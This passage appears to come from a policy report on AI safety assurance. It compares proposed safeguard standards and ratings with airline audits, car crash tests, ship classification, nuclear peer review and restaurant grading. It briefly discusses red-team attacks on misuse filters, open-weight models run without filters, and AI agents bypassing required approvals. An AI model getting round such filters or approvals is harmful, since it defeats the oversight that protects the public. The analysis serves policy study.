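Some developers add a filter against biological misuse on top of refusal training. Chapter 4 would have to specify whether such a filter is state of the art.

Availability is easy to establish for hosted models, because filtering already exists and the Code lists it among its examples of safety measures. The entry would have to say that filtering fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download the model's files and run it without the filter.

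Whether the filter is proportionate depends first on whether it provides any protection. The attacks by the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI showed that strong protection is possible. But both teams attacked complete services, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from filters.

Suppose better tests produced these figures, which are invented:

| Added to refusal training | Hours an expert needs to break it | Ordinary biology questions blocked | Extra running cost |
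|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2% | None |
| List of banned words | 1 | 6% | None |
| Small filter | 8 | 3% | 3% |
| Large filter | 12 | 3% | 20% |
| Ban on all biology | 10 | 100% | 3% |

The list of banned words can be ruled out immediately, because it blocks more legitimate questions than refusal training alone and stops nobody. The ban on biology passes the necessity test only because the one option that protects better, the large filter, costs more to run. The ban still fails on balance, because it would make the service useless to doctors and students.

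That leaves the two filters. The small one adds seven hours for 3 percentage points of cost, or about 0.4 points an hour. Moving up to the large one adds four more hours for another 17 points, or about 4.3 points an hour, which is roughly ten times as much. That extra cost would be hard to justify for most harms. For biological weapons, the precautionary principle might favour the large filter, but the figures aren't enough to decide.

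Outsiders can verify the overall result by opening accounts and attacking the service. They would need to run the same attacks on a version without the filter to measure the filter's contribution. The Code already commits companies to give suitable outside evaluators access to versions with the fewest safeguards, so they could do this if the companies cooperate.

The entry could then call filters state of the art for hosted models, as protection against people without specialist training. The evidence for complete services would get a B, since the two teams tested different systems in different ways. The evidence for the filter alone would get at most a C. The survey in which experts backed filtering wouldn't raise either grade, because it collected opinions rather than test results. The entry would need an early review date, because automated attacks like the AI Security Institute's could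 soon make it obsolete.

### Objections

Developers have most of the evidence, so they could end up defining the state of the art as whatever they already do. Eder and colleagues would guard against this by letting outsiders propose measures and requiring outsiders to check them. That helps, but the report would still depend on what companies choose to show. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter that makes a similar complaint about the AI Act as a whole, that its most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

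Even a standard made entirely of existing practice would be a big improvement for most companies, though. In SaferAI's study, a company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored three times the median. The objection is strongest where no company does well, as with measurable targets for misuse safeguards, because there is no good practice for the report to describe.

The pool of independent experts could also be rather small. Ten of the memo's 17 authors also co-wrote Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues' *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Such overlap is natural in a new field and is not a sign of bad faith, but a report that treated the two documents as separate support for a measure would count many of the same people twice.

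Another worry is that a published standard becomes a ceiling. Once Developer A has the filter described in the report, its managers may see no reason to pay for a better one. If Developer A invents an expensive improvement, publishing it could also raise the standard that Developer A has to meet. The Code says "at least" state of the art and encourages companies to go further, but encouragement is a weak incentive when improvements cost money. Crediting the inventor would help a little. It would also help that rivals would have to match the improvement, which is the reason German industry gives for supporting uniform pollution limits. If a safeguard is cheap for its inventor and expensive for everyone else, the inventor may lobby for its inclusion in the report, and the editors would have to watch for that too.

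Keeping the report current is harder. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety part suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and published test results for its successor less than three months later. A report updated every two years would end up describing safeguards for models no longer in use.

The editors can partly solve this by withdrawing measures faster than they add them. Adding a measure should require evidence from several tests, but a single reproducible method of breaking it may be enough to withdraw it. The report might then recommend nothing for a particular risk for a few months, which is awkward but better than recommending a safeguard that attackers already know how to beat. Leaving the standard unwritten would keep it from looking out of date, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because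 companies and officials could each claim that the standard means what they want.

The most important objection for catastrophic risk is that the best available measure may not be good enough. A table that lists "monitoring of the model's reasoning" as state of the art against loss of human oversight could reassure a reader who doesn't realise this means only that the alternatives are worse. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* argues more generally that the state of the art may give no principled basis for deciding where to stop managing a risk.

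Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, even if it has used the best methods available. This is close to the standard that German law sets for nuclear power. But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to conclude that the best available safeguards are sufficient.

The report should therefore assess adequacy separately for each risk, as chapters 3 and 10 of the outline do. For loss of human oversight, the assessment today would probably be that no measure has convincing evidence behind it. The experts could describe how much risk remains and how unsure they are, but governments would decide how much risk the public should accept, because the experts have no special authority to do so.

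## Public audit registries and safety ratings in aviation, cars, shipping and nuclear power

A hospital is unlikely to read a long report on the best AI controls, but it could look up a star rating or a list of approved companies. Airlines, car buyers, ship insurers and nuclear operators have relied on such ratings and lists for decades, which have changed what companies buy, insure and build. Their effect on safety is harder to measure, and the evidence is strong only for cars.

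### Airlines

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has run the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) since 2003. Auditors examine how an airline manages its operations, including maintenance, crew training and cargo handling. The airline pays for the audit and, once it has corrected any faults they find, joins a public registry, normally for two years. According to IATA's fact sheet (2026), the audit manual contains 916 standards and the registry listed 449 airlines in May 2026.

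The public can see which airlines are on the registry but not what the auditors found. An airline can use a platform run by IATA to share its audit details with partners it chooses, so another airline can learn much more than a passenger can.

Most registered airlines have to stay on the registry to keep their IATA membership. The other 94 aren't members, and one reason for them to register is code-sharing, in which an airline sells seats on another company's flight under its own flight number. If that flight crashes, passengers will blame the airline that sold the tickets, so it has a strong interest in its partner's safety. The American aviation regulator uses IOSA when it approves foreign code-share partners, and the Chinese and European regulators use it in similar ways.

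Airlines also save money by sharing audits. IATA runs a related programme for the companies that load bags and refuel planes. Those companies pay for the audits, and airlines subscribe to read the reports. In 2024, 21 airline groups told IATA that they had cancelled 446 of their own audits as a result, and that they had used the reports when buying services at 271 airport stations.

Registered airlines have fewer accidents per flight than other airlines. IATA (2023) reported that since 2005 they had had 1.40 accidents per million flights, compared with 3.49 for the others. For 2025, IATA (2026) reported rates of 0.98 and 2.55. There were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights that year, so these rates imply about 30 accidents in 30 million flights for registered airlines and 21 in 8 million for the rest. If the two groups were equally safe, a gap like this would occur by chance in only about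 one year in a thousand.

But the two groups differ in much more than the audit. In 2025 turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03. African airlines had a rate of 7.86, and those in North Asia had 0.16. Suppose turboprops made 30% of the unregistered airlines' flights and 4% of the registered airlines' flights. (These shares are invented, but they fit the worldwide total.) Even if the audits did nothing, the two rates would be

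0.30 × 4.08 + 0.70 × 1.03 ≈ 1.95

0.04 × 4.08 + 0.96 × 1.03 ≈ 1.15

which is about half of the actual gap. Differences in airports, weather and national regulators could account for more of it.

IATA's figures also imply that registered airlines outside IATA had more than twice the accident rate of unregistered airlines. IATA members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and non-members had 3.09, which works out to about 21 accidents for members. If all members are on the registry, as the fact sheet states, registered non-members must have had the other nine of the registry's 30 accidents in only about 1.5 million flights, or roughly six per million.

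The registry's advantage in 2025 seems to have come entirely from IATA's members, which carry most of the world's air traffic and might be safer even without an audit. This doesn't show that the audit is useless or harmful, because nine accidents in one year is a small number and IATA may have drawn up its two lists of airlines slightly differently. A better study would follow airlines before and after their first audit and compare them with similar airlines that hadn't joined yet.

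Since 2022, IATA has changed its audit so that auditors concentrate on the areas where each airline is most at risk, and grade how well its safety systems work as well as whether it has them. In 2025 they did 229 of the new audits and found, on average, twice as many faults as in conventional audits, despite checking fewer standards. They may be looking in better places, but it also seems likely that the older audits were passing airlines with unnoticed faults.

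### Cars

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, published its first crash ratings, for seven small cars, in February 1997. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups backed it. In the main test, 40% of the car's front hit a crushable barrier at 64 km/h, to simulate a collision with an oncoming car, and instruments in the dummies recorded the forces on each part of the body. Hobbs and McDonough explained the reasoning in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)*: the law sets a minimum and gives manufacturers no incentive to exceed it, but buyers might reward the ones that do.

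Manufacturers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests, claiming that only cars built like "battering rams" could pass and that a four-star car was impossible, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later, Volvo produced a four-star car. The Rover 100 got one star, and What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that Rover soon withdrew it because the result had put off so many buyers. The design dated from 1980, so Rover would probably have dropped the car soon anyway. In 2001 a Renault became the first car to earn five stars, and the European Commission notes that several of the once hostile manufacturers now use the stars in their advertising.

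Manufacturers also pay for many of the tests. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a model covers the cost, whether a manufacturer, a member of Euro NCAP or somebody else. This sponsor usually picks the laboratory too, but no make can use the same one more than three times in a row. Euro NCAP requires test cars to be randomly selected from normal production. If inspectors find prototype parts, Euro NCAP repeats the test and gives the manufacturer less say in how it selects the next two models.

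These rules help, but cars are also easier to check independently than most things auditors assess, because anyone can buy one from a dealer and crash it. A laboratory that went easy on a sponsor would risk another laboratory showing that it was wrong, so letting the manufacturer pay is less dangerous.

Do the stars mean anything on the road? Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked them against Swedish police reports of collisions between two cars. They couldn't know how violent each crash was, so they used the driver of the other car as a yardstick. They calculated a relative risk for each star level:

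R = (A + B) / (A + C)

where A is the number of crashes that badly injured or killed both drivers, B the number that did so only to the driver of the rated car, and C the number that did so only to the other driver. A value below 1 means that the rated car protected its driver better than the cars it collided with.

| Stars | A | B | C | Relative risk | Relative risk without the effect of weight |
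|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55 | 80 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three | 68 | 59 | 140 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four | 20 | 11 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The correction for weight matters because the heavier car usually fares better in a collision, and the three-star cars averaged 190 kg more than the two-star cars. The study's headline finding was that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than two-star and unrated cars. Compared with two-star cars alone, and after correcting for weight, three-star cars were 16% safer and four-star cars were 21% safer.

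Lie and Tingvall had data on only 59 serious crashes involving four-star cars. Lie also worked for the Swedish road authority, one of Euro NCAP's first members. But he and Tingvall warn that the stars may not predict the safety of an individual model, and that a manufacturer that cares about safety may do well both in the tests and on the road for that reason.

A much larger Swedish study reached a similar conclusion in 2019. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, analysed 202,360 two-car crashes and found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of death was 40% lower, plus or minus 16 percentage points. Part of the difference may be due to age, because five-star cars tend to be newer and new cars have been getting safer for many reasons.

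Buyers had the least influence on manufacturers where a safety feature protected someone else. Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection from the beginning, but manufacturers did little to improve it. At the time of the European Commission's account, fewer than 7% of the cars tested had earned three stars for pedestrian protection and only one had earned four. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *The European New Car Assessment Programme*, report that scores improved markedly after 2009, when Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with a single one. A car could no longer get five stars overall if it did badly on pedestrian protection. The EU also adopted a new law on pedestrian protection that year, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rating.

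Manufacturers have also designed cars for the tests. In the frontal test the dummy's knees always hit the same two spots on the dashboard, so manufacturers removed the hard parts there. Real people sit in different positions, and their knees can hit anything within reach, including the brackets round the steering column. Euro NCAP's inspectors therefore examine the whole area that knees could hit and deduct points for hazards the dummy missed. Since 2007 manufacturers have been able to avoid the deduction by passing an extra test that covers people of different sizes.

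They found another gap in Euro NCAP's testing. It rated the best-selling version of each model, while cheaper versions with less safety equipment were sold in other countries, often in central and eastern Europe. In 2007 Euro NCAP began to demand the same equipment everywhere, and by 2012 it required this for every car it rated. Developer A's control avoids this problem by covering every version of the service that the public can access.

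By 2007 so many cars had five stars for protecting adults that the press was losing interest. This was partly a sign of success, but it meant the rating gave buyers little help in choosing a safer car. Euro NCAP made the rating stricter in 2009, and Euro NCAP (2025) announced the biggest revision since then, with further updates every three years.

Michiel van Ratingen, who runs Euro NCAP, accepts that manufacturers who are paid to deliver five stars will optimise for five stars (Smy, *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*). In response, the testers publish a range of speeds and situations, choose freely within it, and do more testing on ordinary roads. *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (Euro NCAP, 2026) reports that the first two cars rated under the new rules, from BMW and Zeekr, both got five stars. Two cars are far too few to tell whether the new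 tests will separate good cars from bad ones for longer than the old tests did.

### Ships

Ship ratings are much older, and the people who relied on them originally paid for them. In 1760 insurers and merchants who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a society to list ships and grade their condition. Its successor, Lloyd's Register, is now one of about a dozen large classification societies, which survey a ship's hull and machinery and certify that it meets their rules. Insurers, banks and cargo owners generally won't deal with a large ship without this certificate. But today the shipowner chooses and pays the society, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have.

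A shipowner who dislikes one classification society's repair demands can try another. Many governments also authorise these societies to issue the safety certificates that international law requires, so a ship's papers can depend almost entirely on a firm the owner pays. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. The ship was 24 years old and had valid certificates from the Italian society RINA, which French courts later held partly responsible.

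Port inspections provide the check on classification societies. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships that call at their ports and detain the dangerous ones. Each year the Paris MoU publishes tables of how often ships were detained, by flag and by classification society. A detention counts against a society only when inspectors link it to the society's own work.

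The tables deal sensibly with small numbers. For classification societies, the Paris MoU treats a detention rate of 2% as normal and asks whether a society's record over three years is clearly better or worse than that. For N inspections, the boundaries of the middle band are

0.02N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98))

With 1,000 inspections, the limits come to about 12.2 and 27.8 detentions. A society with 12 or fewer is in the top band, one with 13 to 27 is in the middle band, and one with 28 or more is below the middle band. A society with only 100 inspections can't reach the top band even with no detentions, because a clean record that short could easily be luck. An AI benchmark could use the same method to avoid ranking Developer A above Developer B on the basis of six failures.

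Since 2011, the Paris MoU has used the performance of a ship's classification society, along with the ship's age, flag and operator, to decide how often to inspect it. A low-risk ship can go two or three years between routine inspections, but a high-risk ship gets one about every six months. Inspections take time and can lead to an expensive detention, so owners have a reason to prefer a society with high standards. This is probably the system's most useful idea for AI, because it partly reverses the usual incentive to shop for a lenient assessor.

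Its effect on shipping safety is unclear. In the early 1990s the world lost more than 200 large ships a year, according to the insurer Allianz, and it now loses a few dozen. But ships also got satellite navigation, tankers got double hulls, and owners scrapped a lot of old vessels. Inspectors pick ships that look risky, and ports may differ in how strict they are, so a society can have a high detention rate partly because of its customers and where they sail. Detention figures also don't measure sinkings, although a ship with broken pumps and missing lifeboats is presumably more likely to sink.

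### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators compare each other's safety without publishing the results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that owned other reactors realised that an accident at one plant could shut them all down, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All the operators belong to it and fund it through dues.

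A team visits each plant about every two years, usually for a couple of weeks. It includes engineers from other companies, who know where people cut corners because they run similar plants. The team watches the staff at work, interviews them and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The plant's managers get the report, and the heads of the other companies learn how the plant compares with theirs. Neither the report nor the grade is published.

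Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by nuclear plant operators, covers damage to their plants. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. Since the members share the cost of each other's accidents, they have a financial reason to want honest grades, even for a company they are on good terms with.

Private criticism can have serious consequences. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had complained privately about the plant for years, with very little effect. Early in 1988 its president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The letter worked because the board could remove the managers, but it came after the regulator had already closed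 the plant.

Automatic emergency shutdowns, which engineers can count reliably, fell from about seven a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one. It is impossible to say how much of this drop INPO caused, because every operator joined at about the same time and left no comparison group. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators were becoming more experienced.

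Reviewers from the industry can overlook the same problems the industry does. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had taken years, and neither INPO's reviews nor the federal inspectors had caught it.

Secrecy has an advantage, since an engineer will probably admit more to a colleague from another plant than to a reporter or a lawyer. But people who live near a plant then have to trust the operators and the regulator. Confidential comparison seems to work best when a regulator has the power to close a plant. Without such a regulator, the operators could agree to tolerate each other's faults.

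### Which conditions AI shares

People often suggest these industries as models for AI. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) records a February 2026 panel at which the moderator, Gregory Allen, pointed to American car ratings and to the certificates that aerospace suppliers need to get insurance. But AI lacks some of the conditions that made such schemes work.

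| | Airlines | Cars | Ships | US nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of assessed firms | 449 registered airlines | Dozens of makes | About a dozen large societies, tens of thousands of ships | About 20 operators, just over 90 reactors | About 12 developers with safety frameworks |
| Frequency of failures | 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal | Thousands of deaths a year in the EU | Hundreds of detentions and a few dozen large ships lost each year | One major accident, in 1979; minor faults are common | No catastrophe so far; safeguards often fail in tests |
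| Independent outcome data | Government accident investigations | Police and hospital records | Port inspections | Federal regulator's records | Few, and some incident reports stay confidential |
| Buyer with power to refuse | Code-share partners | Drivers and company fleets | Insurers, cargo owners and ports | The operators' own insurer | Large customers and governments, but with no common requirement |

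AI is most like cars when the risk is misuse of a publicly available service, because testers can attack the service from an ordinary account, just as Euro NCAP's founders bought cars anonymously. Models that a company uses only internally are more like an airline's maintenance hangar, which outsiders cannot inspect unless they are given access.

The small number of developers makes AI more like nuclear power, because experts could visit all dozen companies and get to know each one well. But frontier developers compete fiercely, whereas most American power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost nothing by showing one another how they worked. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers also don't own a mutual insurer. A catastrophe at one developer would probably bring strict rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators, but until then each can hope that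 any accident will happen at another company.

Outcome data are incomplete even in aviation. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the required accident reports for 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa. There is no comparable duty to investigate AI accidents and publish the findings. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would also be like pedestrians in car safety, because they would not be the buyers. Pedestrian safety improved slowly while it had a separate rating that car buyers could ignore.

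The biggest difference is that AI catastrophes are too rare to test a rating against. The Swedish researchers had data on 1,779 crashes with serious or fatal injuries and still could conclude little about four-star cars. Even aviation has too few fatal crashes in a single year for a useful comparison, so IATA's rates include every accident that causes more than a certain amount of damage. The most common accidents in 2025 included planes scraping their tails on the runway.

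Suppose a rating divides 12 AI developers perfectly. The six good ones each have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe, and the six bad ones have a chance of 1 in 100. The probability that ten years pass without any catastrophe is

0.999⁶⁰ × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.52

so after a decade there would be about an even chance of having no evidence at all. If a catastrophe did happen, a bad developer would have caused it ten times out of 11. But a completely worthless rating would also have put the culprit in the bottom half one time in two. One catastrophe would therefore tell you very little about whether the rating worked, and it would be a terrible way to find out.

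The nuclear industry counts smaller failures, such as emergency shutdowns. AI assessors could count successful jailbreaks, hours when a filter was switched off, or cases where an AI agent bypassed a required approval. These counts would be valuable, but nuclear engineers understand fairly well how a series of small faults can lead to a meltdown, and nobody has a comparable account for most AI catastrophes.

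Lie and Tingvall found that cars' star ratings correlated with severe and fatal injuries but not with minor ones. If Sweden had recorded only minor injuries, the researchers would have concluded that the ratings were worthless. An AI rating could have the opposite problem, tracking minor failures very well but missing the ones that kill people.

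## How published results could create demand for assurance

Even an accurate safety rating has no effect if nobody acts on it. For an assurance market to grow, customers have to prefer developers with good results, and someone has to find it worth paying for assurance to win those customers. Economists have studied both conditions for half a century, mostly in markets other than AI.

### Hidden quality and silence

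In 1970 George Akerlof explained, with used cars as his example, how a market can lose its best products when buyers can't judge quality. Something similar could happen with AI services. Suppose half of them have strong safeguards and cost $90 a month to run, while the other half have weak safeguards and cost $50. Customers would pay $100 a month for a service they knew to be safe and $60 for one they knew to be unsafe. If they can't tell the two apart, they will pay about $80, so the safer developers lose money on every sale. Those developers cut their safeguards or leave the market, and once customers realise this, the price falls to $60.

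Disclosure could prevent this, and in theory it need not be compulsory. Suppose four developers offer services worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 to a customer, and each can prove its quality for free. If none of them does, customers will pay the average, $70. The best developer therefore proves that its service is worth $100. The other three now average $60, so the $80 developer discloses too, and then the $60 one. Customers can infer that the developer that still hasn't disclosed is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

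If markets reliably worked this way, the STAR registry would be full of frontier developers' answers about their AI controls. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat the failure of unravelling as one of the main theoretical questions in their field. The simplest explanation is that proof costs money. Suppose the value of developers' services is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and proof costs each developer $20 per sale. The developer that is just indifferent between proving its value, v, and staying silent satisfies

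v − 20 = v / 2

because customers value the silent developers at their average, which is half of v. The solution is $40, so two developers in five stay silent, including some decent ones. If proof costs $50, nobody gains by disclosing.

Firms may also choose not to prove their quality even when proof is free. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that this can happen when products differ in several ways and customers want different things. More information can make customers more willing to switch, which forces prices down, so even a high-quality firm may prefer to withhold some of it.

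The absence of a published result is also informative only if the developer could have provided one. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) explains that a missing certificate counts against a product when it was up to the seller to buy one. If buyers purchase the certificates, a missing one may only mean that no buyer asked. For AI, a missing result would be most informative if developers bought their own assessments, but that would create the same conflict of interest that undermined credit ratings. A pooled fund might avoid the conflict and keep missing results informative if each developer could decide whether to have an assessment but not who did it.

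### Restaurant kitchens and heart surgery

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them show diners the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change.

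A restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue before the grades were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hygiene scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness seemed to fall by 20%. This became the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited the fall in illness.

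The fall in illness may have had little to do with the grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that illness was already falling from the peak of a large salmonella outbreak that hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. They also found the same "effect" when they ran the original analysis on neighbouring counties that had changed nothing. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that the decline still shows up against the rest of California. But they agreed that it is statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California, which seems the fairer comparison.

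This weakens the evidence for cleaner kitchens as well as the health claim. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to argue that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner, and not just because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. Without those figures, leniency could explain some of the rise.

The revenue figures matter most for an assurance market because they are some evidence that customers will spend more where a published result is better, but Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. Diners could also easily see the grade, which was a single letter on a standard card at the restaurant door. A purchasing team would have to find and read a registry entry, which it is less likely to do.

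Some cities in the county adopted the rule late, and until then their restaurants could choose whether to display the card. Scores during that voluntary period improved almost as much as under the compulsory rule. This is encouraging for voluntary registries, although Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have been preparing for a rule they expected soon.

New York's experience also supports grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began, compared with the five years before. The same kind of comparison went wrong in Los Angeles, so this result should not carry much weight on its own.

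Publishing results for heart surgeons seems to have done some harm. New York began to publish hospitals' death rates from heart bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons learn things from examining patients that the databases don't record. Suppose a surgeon has 90 straightforward patients, of whom 1% die, and ten difficult ones, of whom 20% die. The overall death rate is 2.9%. The surgeon can cut it to 1% by refusing the difficult patients, without operating any better. If 35% of those ten would die without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.9 to 4.4.

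*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) presents evidence of this kind of selection. It cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. It also compares elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards appeared, more patients had bypass surgery, but surgeons shifted towards healthier ones. Sick patients got better at finding suitable hospitals, but costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest.

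Earlier studies had found dramatic improvements in New York, but they included only people who had the operation, not those whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone admitted with a heart attack, since hospitals can't easily choose those patients. Their conclusion covers only the first few years, and they mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals also took steps to improve.

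An AI developer can get a better result by submitting its safest product for assessment and keeping the riskier ones out of scope. A registry could guard against this by showing what share of the developer's total usage, including use by its own staff, went through the services that the assessor tested. Readers could then see, for example, that a perfect score covered only 20% of usage.

### Who asks for assurance now

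AI developers are the most visible source of demand. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pledge at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", according to CNBC (2026), so the main penalty for breaking it is damage to a company's reputation. The signatories still have to decide who will pay the evaluators, what the evaluators may see and whom they will report to.

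Anthropic has begun by paying for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic. It accepts that this isn't ideal and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which gives Accenture another reason to stay on good terms.

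Developers that invite evaluators also set the timetable. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days of testing on OpenAI's Astra model but got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The White House pledge will probably produce more assessments, but a company could fulfill it with very hurried ones.

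Business customers mostly want to know whether a product will work and whether it will get them into trouble. On 14 October 2026 BSI, the British standards body, launched three assessment schemes that address these concerns. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, one prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for the EU's AI Act. Another tests finished applications, such as chatbots, for things like accuracy and toxic language. The third examines how a company manages a particular product's risks and awards a "Mark of Trust".

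BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. This doesn't show that they would pay extra for validation, and BSI sells validation itself. None of the three schemes is designed to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Insurers ought to be more demanding, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Tomei and colleagues point to commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements in return for better rates. Germany's TÜV inspection companies are an even better precedent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. They didn't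 wait for the government, but they had their own factories to protect from explosions.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, attempts something similar. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines the standard and its audits with insurance for AI agents. In theory this gives it a reason to find faults, since it could share the cost of an agent's mistakes. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that certification involves quarterly attacks on the agent and a yearly review of the certified company's legal, technical and operational controls. AIUC-1 would be a stronger precedent if there were public figures on how much certified companies save on premiums or how often they make claims.

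Other insurers have tried to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted much broader ones. Tomei and colleagues point out that many companies rely on the same few models, which is a good reason for caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for up to $5 million each, and each has a 0.2% yearly chance of a total loss. If their failures are independent, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year. But if all 1,000 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer could owe $5 billion.

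An exclusion could increase demand for audits, because a company that bears its own losses has more reason to check its suppliers. It could also leave victims with nobody able to compensate them. Either way, an insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to care whether Developer A's safeguards work.

The evidence that investors ask for assurance is thin. Biometric Update says they increasingly do, but gives no figures. Investors have funded companies that test AI, which shows that they expect demand for testing, but not that they require assurance from the developers they fund. Governments use evaluators, as when METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, but this is different from requiring an audit before buying a model.

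Regulation creates the most dependable demand. Makers of some high-risk biometric systems will need an outside assessment before they can sell in the EU. BSI launched its scheme even though the deadline has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. California has a voluntary scheme for designating verifiers, and Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps toward similar schemes.

In July 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) in Congress. One of its main provisions concerns independent verification organizations. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes these organizations, helped draft the language, according to CNBC, and OpenAI supports that part of the bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have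 to reintroduce it.

### How big the sector is

| Organisation | Type | Recent funding | Other signs of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Commitments of about $71 million in six months | Fewer than 50 full-time staff |
| Vals AI | For-profit | $40 million at a valuation of $400 million | About 30 staff, up from eight at the start of 2026 |
| Gray Swan | For-profit | $40 million | Named in 11 recent reports on frontier models |

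METR announced its commitments in August 2026. It received $13.6 million in all of 2024, so its funding has grown very quickly, but the money is philanthropic and gives little evidence of what anyone would pay for an assessment.

Vals AI is closer to an ordinary business. It measures how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and engineers, and *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue has already reached eight times its 2025 total. Most of that revenue presumably comes from companies that want to know which model is most useful. But Vals AI is also releasing benchmarks for frontier risks, including one on hacking, so customers who care about usefulness may fund skills and equipment that can also be used to measure those risks.

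Vals's lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, has also backed AI developers, including OpenAI. Gray Swan describes itself as an AI security company, and RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* says it will use part of the money to strengthen its relationships with frontier developers. Anyone who relies on a company's tests should know who owns the company, though neither of these facts shows that the tests are unreliable.

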